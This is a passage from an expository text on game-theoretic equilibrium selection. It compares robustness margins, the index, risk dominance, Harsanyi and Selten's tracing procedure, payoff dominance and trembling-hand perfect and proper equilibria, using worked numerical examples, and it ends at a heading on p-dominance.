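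Every strict equilibrium has an index of +1, and the indices of all the equilibria in a game add up to +1. This explains two facts from van Damme's survey. In almost every game, each index is +1 or −1, so the number of equilibria must be odd for the indices to add up to +1. Pure equilibria are also strict in almost every game, so if such a game has k pure equilibria, it must also have at least k − 1 mixed equilibria with an index of −1.

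An equilibrium with an index of zero may disappear. Pahl discusses a three-player game, due to E. Solan and O. N. Solan, in which each player chooses a or b and everyone choosing each with probability one half is an equilibrium. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of a exceed one half. The gains from choosing a over b are

- 4(x₂ − x₃ + x₂x₃) for player 1,
- 4(x₃ − x₁ + x₃x₁) for player 2,
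- 4(x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂) for player 3.

If players 1 and 2 are indifferent, the first two gains are zero, and solving for x₂ and x₃ turns player 3's gain into 12x₁²/(1 + 2x₁), which is never negative near the equilibrium. If player 3 gets any bonus for choosing a, the gain there is always positive, so player 3 will not randomise and the equilibrium vanishes. If the bonus is for choosing b instead, two equilibria replace the original, one on each side of it. Their indices are +1 and −1, which sum to the original equilibrium's index of 0.

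The index does not distinguish between strict equilibria, since they all have index +1. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) shows that an isolated equilibrium has index +1 exactly when we can make it the only equilibrium of a larger game by adding actions that are all worse replies to it. This is possible for both (Up, Left) and (Down, Right), but not for the mixed equilibrium between them.

### Can we measure how essential an equilibrium is?

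Essentiality is a pass-or-fail test, but a score is easy to define. For a chosen distance r, an equilibrium's score is the largest payoff error that always leaves some equilibrium within r of the original one, where distance is the largest change in any probability.

At the mixed equilibrium of the two-by-two example, errors of size e can change the probability of Up by at most 2e/3 and the probability of Left by at most e/6. If we allow a distance of 0.1, the equilibrium can survive errors up to 0.15. Its score is now positive, but lower than the scores of (Up, Left) and (Down, Right), which are still their margins, 0.5 and 1.

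As the errors approach 0.5, the mixed equilibrium can move all the way to Up. Beyond 0.5, the mixed equilibrium and (Up, Left) can disappear together, and their indices of −1 and +1 cancel.

This score depends on r, and there is no obvious value to choose. It is also hard to calculate in larger games, because we would have to follow every nearby equilibrium as the payoffs change. The index of an equilibrium that is not regular is also hard to calculate. The standard method is to change the payoffs slightly and add up the indices of the equilibria that appear nearby, but Pahl notes that there is no general answer to how small the change must be or how to find all of those equilibria.

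The distinction between an equilibrium staying put and staying nearby also matters when the actions form a continuum, where arbitrarily small payoff errors can break any equilibrium. Suppose a single player chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and gets −x, so the best choice is 0. The method of Lotidis and colleagues subtracts ε·exp(−2x/ε) from this payoff, which changes it by at most ε. But the slope of the payoff at 0 changes from −1 to +1, so 0 is no longer an equilibrium, and the best choice moves only slightly, to about 0.35ε.

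If we measure the errors in the slopes instead, some of these equilibria have a positive margin again. Lotidis and colleagues proved that an equilibrium remains an equilibrium under all sufficiently small slope errors exactly when every move away from it reduces payoffs at some minimum rate. In the example that rate is 1, and slope errors below 1 cannot break the equilibrium. The condition can hold only at a corner of the set of possible actions. It fails at an interior equilibrium because the slopes there are zero, so a continuous game may have no equilibrium that meets it.

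### Copies of an action

A more serious objection to the margin concerns actions that are different in name only. Suppose that Column carries out Right by signing a form, and can use black or blue ink:

| | Left | Right, black ink | Right, blue ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Column loses nothing by changing ink, so (Down, Right) now has a margin of zero in either colour. (Up, Left) still has a margin of 0.5, so it is now maximally robust. The table is more detailed, but the players' situation is the same. If we also split Left into two colours, every pure equilibrium has a margin of zero.

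Merging identical actions before calculating the margin does not fully solve the problem, because an action may also duplicate a mixture of other actions. If Column gains an action equivalent to choosing Right 99 per cent of the time and Left 1 per cent, it yields 1.98 against Down. The margin of (Down, Right) then drops to 0.01, and that of (Up, Left) only to 0.495. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who proposed a set of requirements for a theory of equilibrium in 1986, held that adding either kind of duplicate should make no difference. We could meet this requirement by deleting every action that duplicates another action or a mixture. But an action whose payoffs differ from another's by a hundredth of a point would remain, and would lower the margin nearly as much as an exact duplicate.

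Another remedy is to measure the margin of a set of equilibria. A set fails only when errors leave no member, and no mixture of members, as an equilibrium. In the game with two inks, one such set contains all the equilibria in which Row plays Down and Column plays Right in some colour. Errors below 1 leave at least one of these equilibria in place, because at least one colour remains a best reply to Down. The set therefore has a margin of 1, the same as (Down, Right) had before the split.

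Solution concepts in this part of game theory often select sets of equilibria. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), a solution is a collection of closed, connected sets of equilibria. A connected set has no gaps, so (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) cannot belong to the same set, and the theory can still choose between them. The two ink colours can belong to the same set because all the mixtures between them are also equilibria.

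Near copies would require a looser definition. In the three-by-three example, (a, c) is not an equilibrium, but if we treat (a, a) and (a, c) as one outcome, at least one of the two is always an equilibrium when errors are below 4.75. The limit for (b, b) is 4, so we would then choose the outcome that both players prefer. It is hard to decide how large a group of outcomes to allow. A larger group is never less robust than a smaller one inside it, and the group of all possible outcomes always contains an equilibrium, because every finite game has one.

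The index avoids the problem of copies, but it does not measure degrees of robustness. Pahl describes a recent theorem by Govindan and colleagues showing that, if we may add copies, tiny payoff changes can replace a connected set of equilibria with almost any finite collection of equilibria nearby. Each new equilibrium must have an index of +1 or −1, and their indices must add up to the index of the original set. For example, a set with an index of +1 might become three equilibria with indices of +1, +1 and −1, but it cannot vanish.

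Copies also do no harm in the test that *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* proposes. When the error is in the shares, two copies always have the same payoff, so people can split between the copies in any proportion. Copies lower the margin because the margin allows the payoffs of black and blue ink to be wrong in different ways. If we know the ink makes no difference, we should not allow such errors.

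### Why no consistent rule can choose

A result from 1996 applies to every method of selecting equilibria. Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, showed that three modest requirements together rule out any selection at all. Peleg and Sudhölter (1997), in *An Axiomatization of Nash Equilibria in Economic Situations*, state them as follows, for a rule that assigns a set of outcomes to each game:

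- Non-emptiness: the rule selects at least one outcome in every game.
- One-person rationality: in a game with one player, it selects only actions that give that player the highest possible payoff.
- Consistency: if it selects an outcome, and some players commit to their parts of that outcome and leave, it also selects the remaining players' parts in the game that they now face.

The only rule that satisfies all three is the one that selects every Nash equilibrium. Norde and colleagues proved this for several classes of games, including finite games with mixed strategies. *Minimality of Consistent Solutions for Strategic Games, in Particular for Potential Games* (Peleg, Potters and Tijs, 1996) shows the same for finite games with at least one equilibrium, which are the games where a maximally robust equilibrium exists.

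Half of the proof is short. Suppose that the rule selects an outcome, and let all players but one commit to their actions in it and leave. By consistency, the rule still selects the remaining player's action in the one-person game that is left, so that action must be a best reply. This is true of every player, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

The other half shows that the rule cannot leave out any equilibrium, by finding a larger game whose only equilibrium contains the given one. For (Up, Left) in the two-by-two example, the larger game adds a third player who chooses Keep or Change. Under Keep, Row and Column get their usual payoffs. Under Change, Row gets 1 for Up and 0 for Down, and Column gets 1 for Left and 0 for Right, regardless of what the other does. The third player gets 1 for choosing Keep when the others play (Up, Left) or Change when they play anything else, and 0 otherwise.

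The only equilibrium of this game is (Up, Left, Keep). At (Down, Right, Keep), the third player would switch to Change, the others would then move to Up and Left, and the third player would return to Keep. By non-emptiness, the rule must therefore select (Up, Left, Keep). Fixing the third player's action at Keep leaves the original game for the other two, so by consistency the rule must select (Up, Left) there. Adding a similar third player to the original game shows that the rule must also select (Down, Right). Peleg and Sudhölter's general construction adds a double for each player, who does best by copying that player's action.

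The margin satisfies one-person rationality and, on games with a pure equilibrium, non-emptiness, so it must violate consistency. The game with the third player is an example. Its maximally robust equilibrium is (Up, Left, Keep), because there is no other candidate. After the third player leaves, the maximally robust equilibrium is (Down, Right), so Row and Column would both have to change their plans.

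The third player's departure does not make (Up, Left) any weaker. Row and Column have the same deviation losses as before, because a deviation loss depends only on what the others do, and the third player is still committed to Keep. But (Down, Right) is now an equilibrium too, because only the third player's incentive to switch had ruled it out, and that incentive no longer matters. A supporter of the margin can reply that a better alternative is a good reason to reconsider (Up, Left).

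Every other way of choosing has the same problem on the full class of games, but this defence is weakened by exceptions on smaller classes. Peleg and colleagues found that for several classes of potential games the three requirements allow other rules, such as maximising the potential. If an outcome maximises the potential, the remaining players' actions still maximise it after the others have committed to theirs.

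The margin is inconsistent even among potential games. Add to the three-by-three example a third player who gets the same payoff as the other two and chooses between Keep and Change. Keep leaves the payoff table as it is, while Change makes the payoff 7.9 at (b, b) and 0 everywhere else. At (b, b, Keep), the third player would lose only 0.1 by switching to Change, so that equilibrium's margin is 0.05, and (a, a, Keep) is maximally robust with a margin of 0.25. Once the third player commits to Keep and leaves the game, (b, b) is maximally robust again.

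We can use the margin consistently if we set a standard and accept every pure equilibrium that survives payoff errors of that size, instead of selecting only the most robust one. When some players commit and leave, the remaining players' deviation losses do not change, so an equilibrium that meets the standard continues to meet it. One-person rationality also holds. However, the rule may accept several equilibria or none. In the two-by-two example, a standard of 0.4 accepts both pure equilibria, 0.8 accepts only (Down, Right), and 1.2 accepts neither.

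## How does risk dominance choose between two equilibria?

Risk dominance, a criterion from Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book, compares equilibria by multiplying the players' losses from deviating. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the one with the larger product risk-dominates the other. In the example, Row would lose 10 by deviating from (Up, Left) and Column would lose 1, so the product is 10. At (Down, Right), each player would lose 2, so the product is 4 and (Up, Left) risk-dominates. The margin favours (Down, Right) instead, because it depends only on the smaller loss at each equilibrium, which is 1 at (Up, Left) and 2 at (Down, Right).

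### How much doubt an action can bear

Suppose the payoffs are correct but the players don't know which equilibrium the other is aiming at. Each player is indifferent in the mixed equilibrium, so its probabilities show how much each can doubt the other and still be willing to play their part in (Up, Left). Row is indifferent when the probability of Left is 1/6, which is Row's loss at (Down, Right) divided by the sum of Row's two losses, or 2/(10 + 2). Row can therefore choose Up even if Row believes Column will play Right with probability 5/6. Column needs the probability of Up to be at least 2/3, or 2/(1 + 2), and so can choose Left only if Column believes the probability of Down is at most 1/3.

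| Equilibrium | Doubt Row can bear | Doubt Column can bear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left) | 5/6 | 1/3 | 7/6 |
| (Down, Right) | 1/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

The equilibrium with the larger sum of tolerable doubts also has the larger product of losses. Let the losses of Row and Column be r and c at one equilibrium and r′ and c′ at the other. The doubts they can tolerate at the first are then r/(r + r′) and c/(c + c′). The sums at the two equilibria add up to 2, so the first equilibrium has the larger sum when r/(r + r′) + c/(c + c′) > 1. Multiplying out the fractions turns this condition into rc > r′c′.

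Van Damme also describes risk dominance as a comparison of areas in a square whose sides are the probability of Up and the probability of Left. Up and Left are both best replies in a rectangle that covers 5/6 × 1/3 = 5/18 of the square, and Down and Right are both best replies in one that covers 1/6 × 2/3 = 2/18. The ratio of the areas, 5 to 2, equals the ratio of the products, 10 to 4. In the rest of the square, the best replies are Up and Right or Down and Left, and neither pair is an equilibrium.

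Column gets none of Row's 10, but it matters to Column because it makes Row more likely to play Up. Row needs to give Left a probability of more than 1/6 to play Up. If Column has no idea what Row believes, and treats every probability that Row might give to Left as equally likely, then Column expects Up with probability 5/6, which is more than the 2/3 that Column needs to play Left. Likewise, Row expects Left with probability 1/3, which is enough for Row to play Up.

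### Why multiply?

Harsanyi and Selten showed that the product rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. In van Damme's version, they are:

- Completeness: in every two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, either one equilibrium wins or the two are tied.
- Symmetry: if the players are in mirror-image positions and each prefers a different equilibrium, the two are tied.
- Best-reply invariance: if two games have the same best replies to every belief, the rule gives the same answer in both.
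- Monotonicity: if one player's payoff at an equilibrium rises and nothing else changes, an equilibrium that was winning or tied now wins.

Symmetry, best-reply invariance and monotonicity together determine the answer in the two-by-two example. We first lower Row's payoff at (Up, Left) from 10 to 4, so that both products are 4. We then halve all of Row's payoffs, which does not change any best reply. Row now gets 2 at (Up, Left) and 1 at (Down, Right), while Column gets 1 and 2. The two equilibria are mirror images, so they are tied by symmetry. By best-reply invariance, they were also tied before the halving. When we raise Row's payoff at (Up, Left) from 4 back to 10, (Up, Left) wins by monotonicity.

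If the payoffs for failing to match are not zero, we can make them zero by subtracting from each player's payoffs an amount that depends only on the other player's action. This does not change the best replies, so the same steps work.

The margin violates the axiom of best-reply invariance because changing the units of Row's payoffs can reverse the order of the margins. It also violates the monotonicity axiom because a tie may depend entirely on Column's losses, in which case raising Row's payoff does not break the tie.

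### Product against minimum

If both players lose more by leaving one equilibrium than by leaving the other, the first equilibrium has both the larger product of losses and the larger minimum loss. The two criteria can disagree only when Row loses more by leaving one equilibrium and Column loses more by leaving the other.

The two criteria never disagree in a symmetric two-by-two game, where the players have the same actions and payoff function. If both players choose the same action in each equilibrium, they have the same deviation loss, L. The margin is L/2 and the product is L², so both criteria rank the equilibria by L. If the players choose different actions in equilibrium, as in the Hawk–Dove game, moving to the other equilibrium swaps their losses, so both criteria give a tie.

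Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, points out that every symmetric two-by-two game has a potential function, and that the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the higher potential. Risk dominance and the margin both select the equilibrium with the higher potential in every other two-by-two game with an exact potential and two strict equilibria, so the two criteria agree there too.

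In the two-by-two example, which has no exact potential, (Up, Left) risk-dominates whenever Row's payoff there is above 4. The margin would favour (Down, Right) even if that payoff were a million. The more sensible choice depends on what is uncertain. If Column's payoff of 1 might really be slightly negative, Row's million doesn't make (Up, Left) more robust, because with a negative payoff Column would leave it even when certain that Row will play Up. But if the payoffs are correct and the players doubt only each other's choices, the million matters a great deal, because it lets Column be almost sure that Row will play Up.

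Unlike the margin, risk dominance also doesn't depend on the units of each player's payoffs. Dividing Row's payoffs by ten reduces the products from 10 and 4 to 1 and 0.4, and (Up, Left) is still risk dominant. Changing one player's units multiplies both products by the same number, so we never have to compare Row's payoffs with Column's.

Misdescribing the players' attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Suppose that two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. The stag is worth 5 to each hunter if both hunt it and nothing to a hunter who tries alone, while the hare is always worth 2. *Playing it Safe* (2023) explains that in a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the best reply to a 50 per cent chance of each action. Hunting the stag then yields 2.5 on average, against 2 for the hare, so the stag is risk-dominant. But if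 these numbers are sums of money, and the hunters value money by its square root, the stag is worth 1.12 on average and the hare 1.41, so the hare is risk-dominant. *Playing it Safe* notes that the best-known derivation of risk dominance, from small doubts about payoffs, does not show whether its choice stays the same when risk aversion changes.

The 50 per cent test can't replace the product in asymmetric games. In the two-by-two example, Row would play Up under this test (5 against 1) and Column would play Right (1 against 0.5), leaving both with nothing.

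### The tracing procedure

In larger games there may be no single product to calculate. Harsanyi and Selten instead describe how players who are unsure which of two equilibria to play could reason their way to one. They first remove any action that could never be a best reply, because it is irrelevant to the choice. In the three-by-three example, this removes action c from the comparison between (a, a) and (b, b).

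1. **Prior beliefs.** Each player assumes that the other already knows which equilibrium is the solution, and gives probability z to (a, a) and 1 − z to (b, b). Action a yields 10z and action b yields 8(1 − z), so a is better if z is above 4/9. Nobody else knows this player's z, so they treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They therefore expect the player to choose a with probability 5/9 and b with probability 4/9.
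2. **First plans.** Each player finds the best reply to these expectations. Action a yields 10 × 5/9, or about 5.6, and b yields 8 × 4/9, or about 3.6, so both players plan to choose a.
3. **Adjustment.** The players gradually replace their prior beliefs with each other's actual plans. At stage t, each player gives weight t to the other's current plan and 1 − t to the prior belief. The procedure follows an equilibrium of this modified game as t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 1 the prior beliefs have no weight left, so the path ends at an equilibrium of the original game.

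Here the players' first plans already form an equilibrium, so they never change, and (a, a) risk-dominates (b, b). The margin favours (b, b) only because of action c. Multiplying the deviation losses in the full table would also favour (b, b), since 10 × 0.5 is less than 8 × 8. Without c, the products are 100 for (a, a) and 64 for (b, b).

In a two-by-two game, the prior probability that the first step assigns to a player's equilibrium strategy equals the largest doubt the player can have about the other player and still be willing to play it. In the example, the prior probability of Up is 5/6 and that of Left is 1/3. The best replies to these priors are Up and Left, so the tracing procedure selects (Up, Left), the same equilibrium as the product does.

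The adjustment matters when the players' initial plans conflict. Van Damme works this out for the risky-or-safe game, in which each player gets 4 if both take the risk and 2 if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that the prior probability of taking the risk is 0.5 for the first player and 0.8 for the second. (The first step would instead give 1/3 for each.) The first player initially plans to take the risk, which has an expected payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.8 for playing safe. The second plans to play safe, which has an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 2 for taking the risk.

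As t rises, each player gives more weight to the other's plan. The first player switches to playing safe at t = 1/6. The second would have switched to taking the risk at t = 1/3, but has no reason to once the first is playing safe, so the path ends with both playing safe. If the prior probabilities were 0.6 and 0.9, the second player would switch first and the path would end with both taking the risk.

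For some exceptional priors, both players want to switch at the same moment and the path splits. Harsanyi and Selten have a second version for such cases, which adds a small penalty for giving any action a probability close to zero, follows the resulting path, and lets the penalty shrink to zero. According to van Damme, this version always gives an answer, and it agrees with the simpler version whenever that one works.

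The path can also end at a third equilibrium, and then neither of the original two risk-dominates the other. With more than two players, the simpler version sometimes ends at an equilibrium that is not trembling-hand perfect, a problem that *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium* (2022) tries to fix. Following the path can also take a lot of computation in large games.

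### Cycles

Risk dominance compares only two equilibria at a time, and the comparisons can form a cycle. Van Damme points to an example in Harsanyi and Selten's book, and Miękisz gives another. Even a symmetric game with three actions can have one. In the table below, each number is the payoff to a player who chooses the row's action when the other player chooses the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
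| **A** | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Both players choosing A, both choosing B and both choosing C are all strict equilibria. For any two of them, the third action is never a best reply to a mixture of the other two, so we can use the 50 per cent test:

- Between A and B, B yields 3 on average and A yields 1.5.
- Between B and C, C yields 2.5 and B yields 2.
- Between C and A, A yields 2.5 and C yields 1.5.

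So B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The margin cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each equilibrium a single number. Here the margins are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C.

Harsanyi and Selten resolve this by keeping the equilibria that the fewest others dominate. If several remain, they run the tracing procedure from a prior that gives all of them equal weight. When each action has probability 1/3, B yields 2 and the other actions yield 5/3, so the procedure selects B. The answer then depends on the whole list of candidates, not just on which of two equilibria is riskier.

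Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen proposed a different remedy in 1989. They measure how much doubt each player can tolerate at one equilibrium when the alternative is another, and combine these numbers into a score for the first equilibrium's resistance to the second. They then compare the equilibria using all of their scores. This avoids cycles, but van Damme notes that different ways of combining the players' numbers can give different answers.

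Miękisz prefers a stricter requirement, under which an action must be a best reply whenever the other player chooses it with probability one half, whatever that player does the rest of the time. None of the three actions above meets this requirement. B, for example, is not a best reply to an even mixture of B and C.

### More than two players

Criteria that agree in symmetric two-by-two games can select different equilibria when there are more players. Suppose that each of n players can take a risk or play safe. A player who takes the risk gets 1 if everyone else does too and 0 otherwise, while a player who plays safe always gets x, which is between 0 and 1. Everyone taking the risk and everyone playing safe are both strict equilibria.

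In the first step of the tracing procedure, a player takes the risk if the probability that all the others do is above x. The prior probability that any one player takes the risk is therefore 1 − x, and the probability that all n − 1 others do is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. If this is more than x, everyone taking the risk is risk-dominant.

The margin gives a simpler condition. A player who deviates alone loses 1 − x when everyone else takes the risk and x when everyone else plays safe, so the risky equilibrium has the larger margin if x is below one half, however many players there are. Van Damme reports a third condition, from work with Hans Carlsson, which is derived by assuming slight uncertainty about the payoffs. This condition selects the risky equilibrium only if x is below 1/n, and the equilibrium it selects also maximises the potential.

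The table shows the value of x below which each criterion selects the risky equilibrium.

| Number of players | Margin | Risk dominance | Slight uncertainty about payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

With ten players and x = 0.4, choosing an equilibrium by its margin means each player takes a risk that succeeds only if the other nine all take it too. This is a serious weakness if the players have any doubt about each other, because the margin is calculated from one deviation at a time, with everyone else's strategies held fixed.

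The prior beliefs of the tracing procedure are also questionable, because each player forms them by assuming that all the others are aiming at the same equilibrium, yet the next step treats the others' choices as independent. Güth objected to the first assumption and suggested that players form a separate belief about each opponent. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* credits Kim with showing more generally that criteria which all select the risk-dominant action in two-player, two-action games no longer all select the same action when there are more players.

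### Better payoffs or less risk?

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten used risk dominance only when payoff dominance did not decide between the equilibria. They therefore chose the risky equilibrium of the risky-or-safe game, although the product of the losses is 1 there and 4 at the safe equilibrium. They argued that rational players can rely on each other to do what is best for all of them. If both players know this, neither doubts the other, so it no longer matters that a little doubt would make the safe action better.

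Payoff dominance can change its selection even when the players' best replies stay the same. Suppose we subtract 3 from a player's payoff whenever the other player takes the risk. Each now gets 1 if both take the risk, 2 if both play safe and 0 otherwise. Because each player chooses alone, neither can affect whether the 3 is subtracted from their own payoff, and the best replies don't change. The safe equilibrium is now better for both, so payoff dominance switches to it. Risk dominance selects the safe equilibrium in both games. A supporter of payoff dominance has to explain why the recommendation should reverse when neither player has a new reason to act differently.

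Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that letting the players talk beforehand may not help them settle on an equilibrium. He used a game that *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) later tested. Each player gets 9 if both take the risk and 7 if both play safe. If they choose differently, the one who plays safe gets 8 and the other gets 0. The risk is therefore worth taking only if the other player will take it with probability at least 7/8. A player who intends to play safe still wants the other to take the risk, because that raises the payoff from 7 to 8, and so would agree to take the risk and then play safe. Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do", so it gives neither player a reason to raise their estimate of that probability.

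Harsanyi and Selten already discussed this argument in their 1988 book. They accepted that communication might not be enough, and concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential must make it part of the definition of rationality. That is consistent, but it assumes that the players trust each other without giving them a reason to.

Other economists doubted that talk would be so useless. Joseph Farrell thought it depends on whether a player chooses an action before or after sending the message. Aumann's argument is compelling if the player has already chosen. But a player who sends the message first, and expects the other to believe it, does best by keeping to it, since 9 is more than 8. Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought Aumann's argument was strong but still expected communication to bring players to the better equilibrium. In Charness's experiment it usually did when players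 sent the message before choosing an action.

Aumann's argument also applies only when a player who intends to play safe would gain from misleading the other player. In the two-by-two example, a Row player who intends to play Down wants Column to play Right, so has no reason to promise Up. In the hunting game, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, so gains nothing by lying.

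Choosing what is best for everyone can also be self-defeating. In a three-player game that van Damme describes, the third player can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let the first two play on. Those two can then reach an outcome that gives all three players 2, or one that gives the first two 3 each and the third nothing. The outcome that gives everyone 2 is an equilibrium and payoff-dominates ending the game. But if the first two players can act together in their shared interest, they will move to the outcome that gives them 3 each. The third player will foresee this and end the game at once.

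Harsanyi later dropped payoff dominance in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), crediting Aumann's arguments for the change. The new theory measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate a probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. It considers all the equilibria together, so it avoids pairwise comparisons, which can form a cycle.

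The dispute also applies to the margin, which agrees with risk dominance in every symmetric two-by-two game. In Aumann's game, the margin is 0.5 for the risky equilibrium and 3.5 for the safe one. Anyone who thinks that rational players should take the risk must also reject choosing the equilibrium with the larger margin in that game.

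## Which equilibria survive players' mistakes, and how large may the mistakes be?

In Aumann's game, taking the risk is worthwhile only if the other player takes it with probability at least 7/8. A player might expect a lower probability out of distrust, but mistakes can also lower it. If a trustworthy partner means to take the risk but presses the wrong button one time in five, playing safe is still better. So we can also judge an equilibrium by the mistakes it survives.

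### Trembling hands

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975). Selten wanted to rule out equilibria that depend on empty threats. Suppose a firm is considering entering a market where a chain store threatens a price war. If the firm stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 3. If it enters, the store can fight, which leaves both with 0, or give in, which gives the firm 3 and the store 1. Staying out is a best reply to the threat, and the threat doesn't lower the store's payoff as long as the firm stays out, so together they form a Nash equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the firm will enter by mistake, the store does better by planning to give in.

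Trembling-hand perfection models mistakes in a simultaneous-move game by requiring every player to play every action with at least some small probability. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one pattern of mistakes, it is the limit of equilibria of the changed games as these probabilities shrink to zero. Equivalently, some sequence of strategies converges to the equilibrium and gives every action a positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies at every step of the sequence.

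The game that had a worthless margin at its better equilibrium shows how this works:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 100, 100 | 0, 100 |
| **Down** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players aim for (Up, Left), but Column plays Right by mistake with probability ε. Up then yields Row 100(1 − ε), and Down yields 100(1 − ε) + ε. Down is better for Row however small ε is, and Right is better for Column by the same reasoning. In the changed game, both players therefore play Up and Left as rarely as the rules allow, so only (Down, Right) is trembling-hand perfect.

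When ε is one in a thousand, Row gains only a thousandth of a point by moving to Down, but if both players follow the test's recommendation, they end up with 1 instead of 100. The test checks only whether a player gains by leaving an equilibrium, not how much.

Down weakly dominates Up, so it never yields less and sometimes yields more. No trembling-hand perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated action, because possible mistakes give every combination of the others' actions positive probability, which makes the dominating action strictly better. Van Damme reports that, conversely, every equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is perfect in two-player games.

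With three players, an equilibrium in which nobody plays a dominated action need not be perfect. Suppose that the first player chooses between A and B, and that each of the other two has one action that is always best. A and B give the first player the same payoff if neither of the others makes a mistake. A gives 1 more if exactly one of them does, and B gives 1 more if both do. Neither action dominates the other. But if the others each make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, independently, exactly one of them errs about 2 per cent of the time and both err only 0.01 per cent of the time. A is therefore better, and the equilibrium with B is not perfect. It would survive only if mistakes tended to happen together, which Selten's definition rules out.

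### Why a perfect equilibrium always exists

Every finite game has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Requiring players to play every action with at least some minimum probability only narrows their range of mixed strategies. The range is still closed and convex, and payoffs still change continuously with the probabilities, so the usual proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium also works for the changed game. We can set the minimum to 1/10, then 1/100, and so on (starting lower if a player has more than ten actions), and pick one equilibrium each time. The probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is trembling-hand perfect by definition.

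The limit is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. An action that is not a best reply at the limit is not a best reply at nearby strategies either, so players there give it only the minimum probability, which shrinks to zero.

Existence is thus guaranteed even in matching pennies, where there is no pure equilibrium and so no maximally robust one. In fact, any equilibrium in which all players use all their actions is perfect, because we can take the equilibrium itself as every step of the sequence. The mixed equilibrium of the two-by-two example passes for this reason, although an arbitrarily small payoff error can break it. (Checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect can be hard in larger games.)

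### Which mistakes?

An equilibrium needs only one favourable pattern of mistakes to be perfect, and the pattern may be far-fetched. Van Damme gives an example, here with one of its payoffs set to 2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Whether an equilibrium is perfect can depend on an action that no sensible player would choose. In (Up, Right), Column's choice matters only if Row makes a mistake. Left is better by 1 if Row plays Middle, and Right is better by 1 if Row plays Down. If Down is the more likely mistake, Right is a best reply and (Up, Right) is perfect. But Down yields Row less than Middle or Up whatever Column does. If we delete it, Middle is the only possible mistake, so Column prefers Left and (Up, Right) is no longer perfect.

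Myerson, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), responded with a stricter test. Players presumably take more care to avoid worse mistakes, so these should be much rarer. In an ε-proper combination of strategies, every action has positive probability, and if one action yields a player less than another, it is at most ε times as likely as the other. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such combinations as ε shrinks to zero.

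Near (Up, Right), Middle yields Row about 1 and Down yields 0. Properness therefore requires Down to be much rarer than Middle, so Column prefers Left and (Up, Right) is not proper. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect. Ruling out (Up, Right) depends on the theory of mistakes, though. Harsanyi and Selten used a version in which all mistakes are equally likely, which would make Column indifferent between Left and Right, so (Up, Right) would survive.

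We could avoid choosing a theory of mistakes by requiring an equilibrium to survive all small mistakes, but some games have no such equilibrium. Suppose Row gets 1 for Up and 0 for Middle or Down, whatever Column does. Column gets 1 at (Middle, Left) and (Down, Right), and 0 otherwise. Row always plays Up in equilibrium, and Column can do anything. If Middle is the more likely mistake, only (Up, Left) survives, and if Down is more likely, only (Up, Right) does. Kohlberg and Mertens kept the strong requirement but applied it to sets of equilibria. Here the set containing (Up, Left) and (Up, Right) passes, since at least one of them survives any small mistakes.

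### Strict equilibria always pass

None of these tests can choose between strict equilibria. Take a strict equilibrium and let δ be the probability that at least one of the other players makes a mistake. With probability 1 − δ, a player who switches to a given alternative loses some positive amount L. With probability δ, the player may gain, but at most some fixed amount g. Staying is strictly better if

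(1 − δ)L > δg,

which is true for every sufficiently small δ, whatever the mistakes are. All players therefore play their equilibrium actions as often as the rules allow, and as the mistakes vanish, these strategies converge to the equilibrium. It survives all patterns of small mistakes, so it is also trembling-hand perfect.

Proper equilibrium also requires mistakes that lose a player more payoff to be much less likely than those that lose less. Myerson's existence proof uses a fixed-point argument to show that such mistakes exist. The same argument works if we consider only strategies close to the strict equilibrium, because each player's equilibrium action is the unique best reply to all of them.

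All these tests assume that mistakes are vanishingly rare. Every strict equilibrium passes them, because a player who deviates from one loses more than they could gain by guarding against such rare mistakes. To separate strict equilibria, we have to ask how frequent mistakes can become before a player would rather switch strategies.

### p-dominance

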